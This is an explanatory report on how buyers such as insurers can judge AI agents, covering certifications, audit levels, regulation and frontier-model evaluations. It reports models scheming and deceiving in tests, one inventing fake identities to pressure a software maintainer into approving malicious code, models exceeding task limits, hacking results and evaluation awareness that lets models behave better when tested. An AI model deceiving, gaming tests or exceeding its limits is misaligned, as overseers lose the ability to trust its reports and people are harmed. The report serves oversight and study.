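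Quarterly testing improves on an annual audit, but if the vendor changes its model the day after a test, an agent that handles a million claims a year could process almost 250,000 before the next one. AIUC-1 covers part of this gap by requiring vendors to test the agent themselves and get formal approval before certain changes, including a new model, material changes to the standing instructions and changes to the guardrails. The approver works for the vendor, so an insurer that wants to rerun its own claims before a change needs a contract that requires advance notice.

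### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, partnered with AIUC. Their joint certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). This appears to be the certification that the AICPA is now piloting.

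AIUC-1 complements SOC 2 fairly well, adding attacks on the agent and checks of agent-specific safeguards to SOC 2's tests of the vendor's general controls. Vendor B from the earlier comparison had a clean SOC 2 report even though nobody had tested how its agent handled hidden instructions in documents. Under AIUC-1, it would have to let outside testers try such instructions every quarter. A vendor could no longer avoid this testing by choosing only the security category of SOC 2.

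"Comprehensive" is too strong a word for the result, at least for a buyer. Neither the SOC 2 report nor the AIUC-1 certificate requires a test of the claims agent on this insurer's policy wordings, and neither examines how the developer trained the model. They may also differ in scope. For example, a vendor could have a SOC 2 report on its whole claims platform and an AIUC-1 certificate that covers one agent on it but excludes the tool that issues payments. The insurer should compare the system description in the SOC 2 report with the scope of the certificate before treating them as a pair.

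AIUC accepts much of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates and model cards can inform a financial firm's checks on a supplier, but don't show that a particular use of AI is properly set up and controlled. This concession is more persuasive because AIUC has a commercial interest in outside assurance, which it disclosed.

### Trials in Singapore

How to test an AI product depends heavily on the product. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), one of the larger attempts to test real products, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. The AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up, ran the pilot with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for its application and worked out how to test them. The organisers wanted to learn how to do this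 kind of testing, so they did not hold every product to a common pass mark.

The pilot's main lessons support the method described above. Participants found that the risks worth testing depended on the context, and that choosing them took effort. Nobody had a suitable set of test cases ready, so people and models had to create realistic, unusual and hostile ones. The organisers also concluded that testing final outputs may not be enough, and suggested checking intermediate steps too. For the claims agent, a tester could check whether it retrieved the right policy before judging its decision. A test of outputs alone would pass an agent that read the wrong policy but still refused the claim correctly.

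AIUC warns in its submission that a model's written explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached a decision. To check the steps an agent takes, AIUC therefore prefers records of events, such as which documents the agent retrieved, which tools it used and who approved the result. These records are also easier to grade, since a tester can see from a log whether the agent opened the right policy.

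The Singapore pilot found that large tests need AI graders because human review doesn't scale, but that testers need to design the graders carefully and check them against human judgements. It also found that simpler methods sometimes work. A short program can compare the amount the agent paid with the amount the policy allows, and it will be cheaper and more reliable than an AI grader.

The pilot is good evidence of the practical problems of testing, but only weak evidence of its benefits. Organisations that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the tested products later caused less harm than untested ones. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. The sandbox still matches organisations with testers, but it also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and planted instructions,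 which makes it more relevant to the claims agent.

### A framework for examining the whole system

Kim and colleagues also built a four-part method for examining both management and results. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life. An interview guide gives the assessor questions for each group, from managers and developers to users and the people the system affects. A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at each stage, so that the assessor can grade both the work and its results. Finally, a report template has room for recommended improvements.

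For the claims agent, this would bring in people whom AIUC-1's tests don't involve. A policyholder might explain that the agent keeps asking for receipts that were destroyed in a fire. An adjuster might admit to approving drafts without reading them because the daily target leaves no time. A test on old claims might miss either problem.

The researchers tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early signs that the method was sound, that assessors could use it in quite different organisations, and that it uncovered problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

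These results are encouraging but preliminary. The team that designed the method also applied it, so a less committed assessor might find fewer problems or struggle with the instructions. The six outside experts who judged the method lacked the team's experience of using it. Nobody compared it with a cheaper alternative, such as a week of ordinary testing. Kim and colleagues say it would take larger, longer studies to establish the method's long-term value.

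Kim and colleagues want assessors to look at a system at several stages, since problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix early. This is difficult for buyers to arrange. By the time an insurer sees the claims agent, the vendor has already made most of the important choices. A large customer might persuade the vendor to involve an assessor before the next major version, but a small one will probably have to settle for tests of the finished product.

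### Conformity assessment under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the system meets them, the vendor signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

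Most vendors of high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves, under a procedure called internal control. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. No outsider has to review any of this beforehand, although regulators can ask for the documents later.

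Other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. On the Act's list of high-risk uses, these are mainly biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Their vendors can still choose internal control if they fully apply the official European standards, or specifications that the European Commission adopts in their place. If they don't, or if neither exists yet, they must use a notified body. That body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the vendor's don't satisfy it. BSI already advertises assessments for biometric systems.

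AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, normally goes through the outside assessment that the product's safety law requires, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, or pricing life and health insurance | Vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems | Vendor if it fully applies the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
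| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | Normally an outside body, under the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Property claims agent | No one, unless a change of purpose makes it high-risk | Not applicable |

A CE mark on an AI system therefore doesn't always mean that an outside body checked the system. A hiring tool's mark will usually be first-party evidence. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number appears after the CE mark.

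Self-assessment has some value. The vendor has to write down its reasoning and sign a legal declaration, and regulators can fine it for breaking the rules. The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy and how the vendor measured it. The Act doesn't set a general minimum for accuracy, so a mediocre hiring tool could pass if its vendor judged its accuracy appropriate for the purpose. But a buyer can test the stated figure and question the vendor if its own results are worse.

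Unlike most certificates, a conformity assessment also lapses when the vendor substantially modifies the system, and the vendor must repeat it before supplying the new version. Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification, depending on whether the vendor planned for the change in its original assessment and whether the change affects compliance. The vendor makes that judgement first, and it has an incentive to conclude that the change was minor.

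If the insurer used the claims agent to price health cover, the agent would become high-risk, and the insurer would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself, even though it has never seen the model the product is built around.

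## What outside scrutiny do model developers undergo?

Some outsiders get to look inside leading AI models, though few insurers ever will. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what these outsiders test and how much access developers give them, and proposes a scale for how much confidence the results deserve. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. The paper also bears on the certificates in the insurer's folder, because it argues that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

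### Who examines the models

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some leading models before release, mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and replaced an earlier safety institute, as CGTN (2026) reported. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues note that the two institutes' tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Customers benefit from those fixes even if they never see the test results.

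The US government has since added a more secretive process. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that an order in June told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models 30 days before release, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* notes that this is voluntary. In August, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. An insurer therefore can't find out what a model had to do to pass.

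Outside government, the non-profit METR tests how well models carry out long tasks without help and whether they could escape their developers' control. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Developers also hire security companies to attack their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

These are the best-known cases, but they are not typical. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Only a few developers took part, all voluntarily. The evaluators mostly tested what models could do and, increasingly, what they tended to do, such as deceive people. They paid much less attention to how the companies managed risk.

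### Tracing the claims in one system card

Developers report outside tests mainly in system cards, alongside many more tests of their own. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 includes an unusually frank account of one outside test. Apollo Research found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version, but its claim that this version behaved better rested largely on its own tests.

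The British and American government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, for risks involving weapons, hacking and autonomous action. The card lists these subjects but includes little about the results. It also doesn't make clear how long the outside testers had with the model or how much access they had to its internals. Most of the other claims in the card, which is more than 100 pages long, come from Anthropic alone.

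Later in 2025, METR reviewed a separate report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and broadly agreed. An outsider who checks a company's whole argument can catch gaps that test scores would not reveal. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first to reach even the lowest level of their scale.

Brundage and colleagues found that some other cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them, and that many omit details of the method. Developers usually work with evaluators under confidential contracts, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. Developers can also strongly influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what gets published. A sentence such as "external experts found no significant risk" could refer to anything from three days with the public product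 to three months with the company's internal records.

### What each kind of access can rule out

An assessor with "black-box" access can send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a danger exists if, for example, the model writes one working piece of attack software. Failing to find a danger is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a more skilful tester might have found one.

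Assessors can learn more about a product if the developer switches off its safeguards. Suppose an assessor asks a product for help with hacking in 200 different ways, and it refuses every time. The refusals could come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks such requests. If the developer turns off the filter and the model then helps with 60 of the 200 requests, the assessor knows that the product's safety depends on the filter. An insurer would want to know this, because its vendor may get the model through a host that runs different filters.

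Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some of it from customers. An assessor who can read it has a better chance of noticing "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test. But written reasoning can mislead. An assessor can study the calculations behind an answer if given "gray-box" access, which covers some of the model's internals, or "white-box" access, which covers all of them. An assessor who is allowed to train the model further can also check whether a little training brings out an ability it seemed to lack.

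An assessor with complete access to a model still learns little about the company that made it. For example, a developer may require its safety team to approve every release. The assessor can read this rule in a policy document and find the approval in the decision records, but may need to interview staff to learn that managers demanded that approval the evening before the release. Records of how the company used its computers can show whether it trained a model that it never mentioned to the assessor.

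Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. Auditors might examine only the developer's best-known model, when the developer also has small, cheap models, versions adapted for particular customers and versions used only by its own staff. The vendor of the claims agent may well have chosen a cheap model to save money, in which case even a thorough examination of the best-known one would reveal little about the model that reads the claims. Auditors might also check the security of the public service but not of the place where the developer stores its model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditors tested.

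### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. The readiness dates are as of January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
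|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; safety documents; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
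| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of all models; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and mostly takes the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could notice an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but would probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit.

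An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model under examination is the one customers get, and looks for signs that the company reported only its favourable results. This can expose carelessness but is unlikely to expose deliberate concealment, because the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying.

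AAL-3 relies much less on that assumption. Auditors follow the company for years, watch major decisions as they happen and can look into anything that worries them. They could still miss an elaborate deception in which someone had tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even then, and the paper compares it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty. It could be used for an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

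The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An AAL-3 audit might establish with near certainty that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a buyer who reads "AAL-3" in a sales brochure as a safety grade would be making a serious mistake.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the second group could include, for example, any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best. They describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time, so most outside testing fell below their recommended minimum. Some outside assessors have since had deeper access. METR, for example, used internal company data for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The levels are designed for models whose weights are secret, and only part of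 the scheme applies to open models such as Kimi or Llama.

The proposal comes from people who stand to gain from more auditing. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a research institute that AIUC helped to fund, and AIUC sells assurance for AI agents. Two of the co-authors work at AIUC, and others work at METR and Apollo Research, which could expect work from a growing audit industry. The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with all of it. A reader might reasonably discount its support for more audits. Its account of what an auditor can and can't learn from each kind of access is easier to check and less influenced by funding.

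### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

The most obvious objection to audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make them cheaper, though they admit that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power. They also suggest using the lower audit levels where a mistake would do less harm. Fees are a weak objection for the largest developers, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. Engineers' time and any delay to a release could cost such a company more than the fee. The fee would be a greater burden for a small developer, and if audits are voluntary, careful companies take on an expense that careless ones avoid. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for wide participation.

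Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor's laptop could leak model weights or a list of unfixed security holes, and an auditor with several clients might carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already manage such risks during mergers and financial audits. Auditors can work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, and a firm can limit the most sensitive material to a few people. Auditors need protection too, since a developer that sees their private test questions could train its next model on them. Some software can keep each side's secrets from the other. OpenMined has tried its version with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues' reply is convincing for the documents and interviews that AAL-2 requires, but secure ways to give the complete access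 that AAL-3 requires are still largely at the research stage.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest of these problems. An audit team needs to understand AI testing, security and corporate governance, and for some risks it also needs specialists in subjects such as biology. Many of the best candidates used to work for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. A lead auditor could also assemble a team from several firms. These measures would make better use of existing experts but add few new ones, so Brundage and colleagues also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors, without a drop in quality. They doubt that governments could do most of the auditing instead, because governments have trouble hiring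 and keeping the same people.

### What the EU code requires

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test any model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through a full assessment. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it started looking early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are in short supply, the second exception could matter a good deal.

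After release, signatories are also supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. The code covers more areas than American state laws do. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The California and New York laws fully cover only information security.

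### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires audits only of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Some other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, also apply to smaller frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

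The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. But the developer writes the framework, so, as with a SOC 2 report, a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as with its own policies.

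According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A federal rule could eventually replace the state audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must identify any federal requirements at least as strict as its own, and that complying with those can count as complying with the Illinois law.

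The law's reporting requirement takes effect a year before its audit requirement. When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can put basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, in a system card. DLA Piper (2026) lists transparency reports among the provisions that Illinois shares with California and New York. California has required large developers to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators since January 2026.

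### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

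1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

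The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also does not define what qualifies someone to be an auditor. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such audits, raises this gap in *Schellman CEO*.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The White House set no date for any auditor to finish its work.

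That gives six of the world's largest AI companies four weeks to hire from the same small group of experts. An auditor who starts in December may also have no minimum standards to check the controls against until the end of January, and the company being audited will have written them. A company could keep its promise with either a short engagement in which the auditor relies on what the staff say or a long one in which the auditor can look at anything.

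Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. Both host other companies' models and also offer their own, so an insurer whose agent runs on a model made by Amazon or Microsoft can't cite the accord.

### What reaches the buyer

Most of the findings from this scrutiny go to someone other than the buyer.

| Scrutiny | Who receives the findings | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by government institutes | The developer and the government | What the institute or developer chooses to publish |
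| Tests by non-profits and companies | The developer | A passage in the system card, and sometimes the tester's own report |
| Evaluations under the EU code | The developer and the EU's AI Office | At most a summary |
| Audits under the White House accord | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing promised |
| Audits under the Illinois law | The developer and the state | A summary and a redacted report, from 2028 |

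An insurer that signs a contract for the claims agent in February 2027 will probably have a system card with a few paragraphs on outside tests, and perhaps a longer report from METR or the UK institute. It will probably also know that the model's developer has hired an auditor. The insurer can ask to see more under a confidentiality agreement, as customers routinely do with SOC 2 reports, but the request would have to go through a vendor with thirty employees, and the developer has little reason to agree. If the vendor's salesperson cites the accord as proof that the model has passed an independent audit, the insurer should ask for the date and scope of the report, because the auditor may barely have started by then.

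## Does safety evaluation keep pace with the models?

A careful, correct report from an outside evaluator can still be out of date by the time the insurer reads it, because leading developers release new models every few months. How outdated it is depends on what the evaluator tested. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a company's network. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as ignoring the limits of a job to finish it. A safeguard test checks for ways around the refusals, filters and monitoring that prevent misuse.

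A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of how a model will do on the others. The model inside the claims agent might be able to forge a repair invoice, have no tendency to do so, and still forge one for a fraudster who words the request cleverly.

Evaluators are best at measuring what models can do, although some of their hardest tests are now too easy for new models almost as soon as the tests are ready. They are falling behind in measuring how models tend to behave, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Safeguards appear to be getting stronger, but most of the recent evidence comes from the developers.

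### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and in 3 of 10 on an industrial control network that no model had beaten before. (Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would give the newer one at least that big a lead about 18% of the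 time.)

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted way in and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to companies. AISI published these results on 1 December 2026:

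| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time on its ranges, AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools.

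The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Without that error, they might have taken longer or sometimes failed. Even under these conditions, 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

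AISI still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its safety framework. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In August, OpenAI's preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out that level.

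*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, is a little more reassuring. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators presumably mean different things by "hardened". An insurer's impression of the model could differ considerably depending on which of the two reports it received.

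### When every model passes

A test is saturated when all the models taking it get nearly full marks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose one model fails one task in 1,000 and another fails one in 100,000. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.9% chance, so both will probably score 100% even though the first fails a hundred times as often.

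A test that every model fails is just as uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and its success rate alone can't show how close it came. The same developer's next model succeeded every time, so the test went from too hard to too easy within one generation. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Time and cost still distinguish the two Astra models, since the newer one needed less than half as much of each, but they can't show whether either model could beat a harder network.

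Irregular had the same problem with its tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, so that test can still register higher scores.

Evaluators can respond with harder tests, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The gap may be partly because the newer flaws are harder and partly because the model saw discussions of the older ones in training. A buyer who sees "100%" in a sales presentation should ask whether a newer version of the test exists.

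METR has also extended its tests of how well models carry out long tasks. The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities on such tasks are becoming harder to measure.

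Long tests are expensive to build because METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Models could in principle build the tests, which would let evaluation speed up along with everything else, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers did not consider any of them useful. So far, people still have to come up with the good tests, though AI can run and grade many more tests than people can.

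### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

How fast evaluators have to work depends on how fast developers improve their models, and one developer's pace now has an outside estimate. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so this was a review of records and not a safety test.

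Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about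 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. That is better than a report with undisclosed gaps, but the public can't check the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement.

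METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). "Less than two" and "about two" can describe the same number, but they give readers different ideas of how close the company is to a warning threshold.

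METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on the same section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". A vendor could therefore truthfully tell the insurer that METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusions both times, without mentioning the problems METR found with the evidence.

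### Models that recognise a test

Propensity tests can still uncover bad behaviour in the newest models. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during an AISI test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting the boundaries of a task, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests found the model exceeding them.

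Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, since training may have taught it to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models spotted tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, which is the kind of test an insurer would want for a claims agent.

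A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests. The true rate may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, though it still did about as well as earlier models or better. The increase is fairly direct evidence that awareness of being tested had improved its results.

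By early 2026, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, could lead an outside evaluator to stop testing early. Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February. According to Anthropic's card for the model, Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without many more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the same model would sabotage the company's work. Among other concerns, METR wrote that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

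Suppose an evaluator gives the claims agent's model 300 chances to misuse a policyholder's file, and it takes none of them. If the model never recognises that it is being tested, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misuse is about 1%. If it recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 are informative, and the bound rises to about 5%. If it recognises all of them, the result is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The evaluator usually doesn't know which case is closest to the truth.

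This weakness doesn't affect bad results, because a model that misbehaves when it detects a likely test probably behaves no better otherwise. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work. Unlike outside evaluators, the insurer can watch how the agent handles genuine claims after it goes into service.

### Do safeguards now take longer to break?

Developers say safety evaluation is keeping pace, at least for hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

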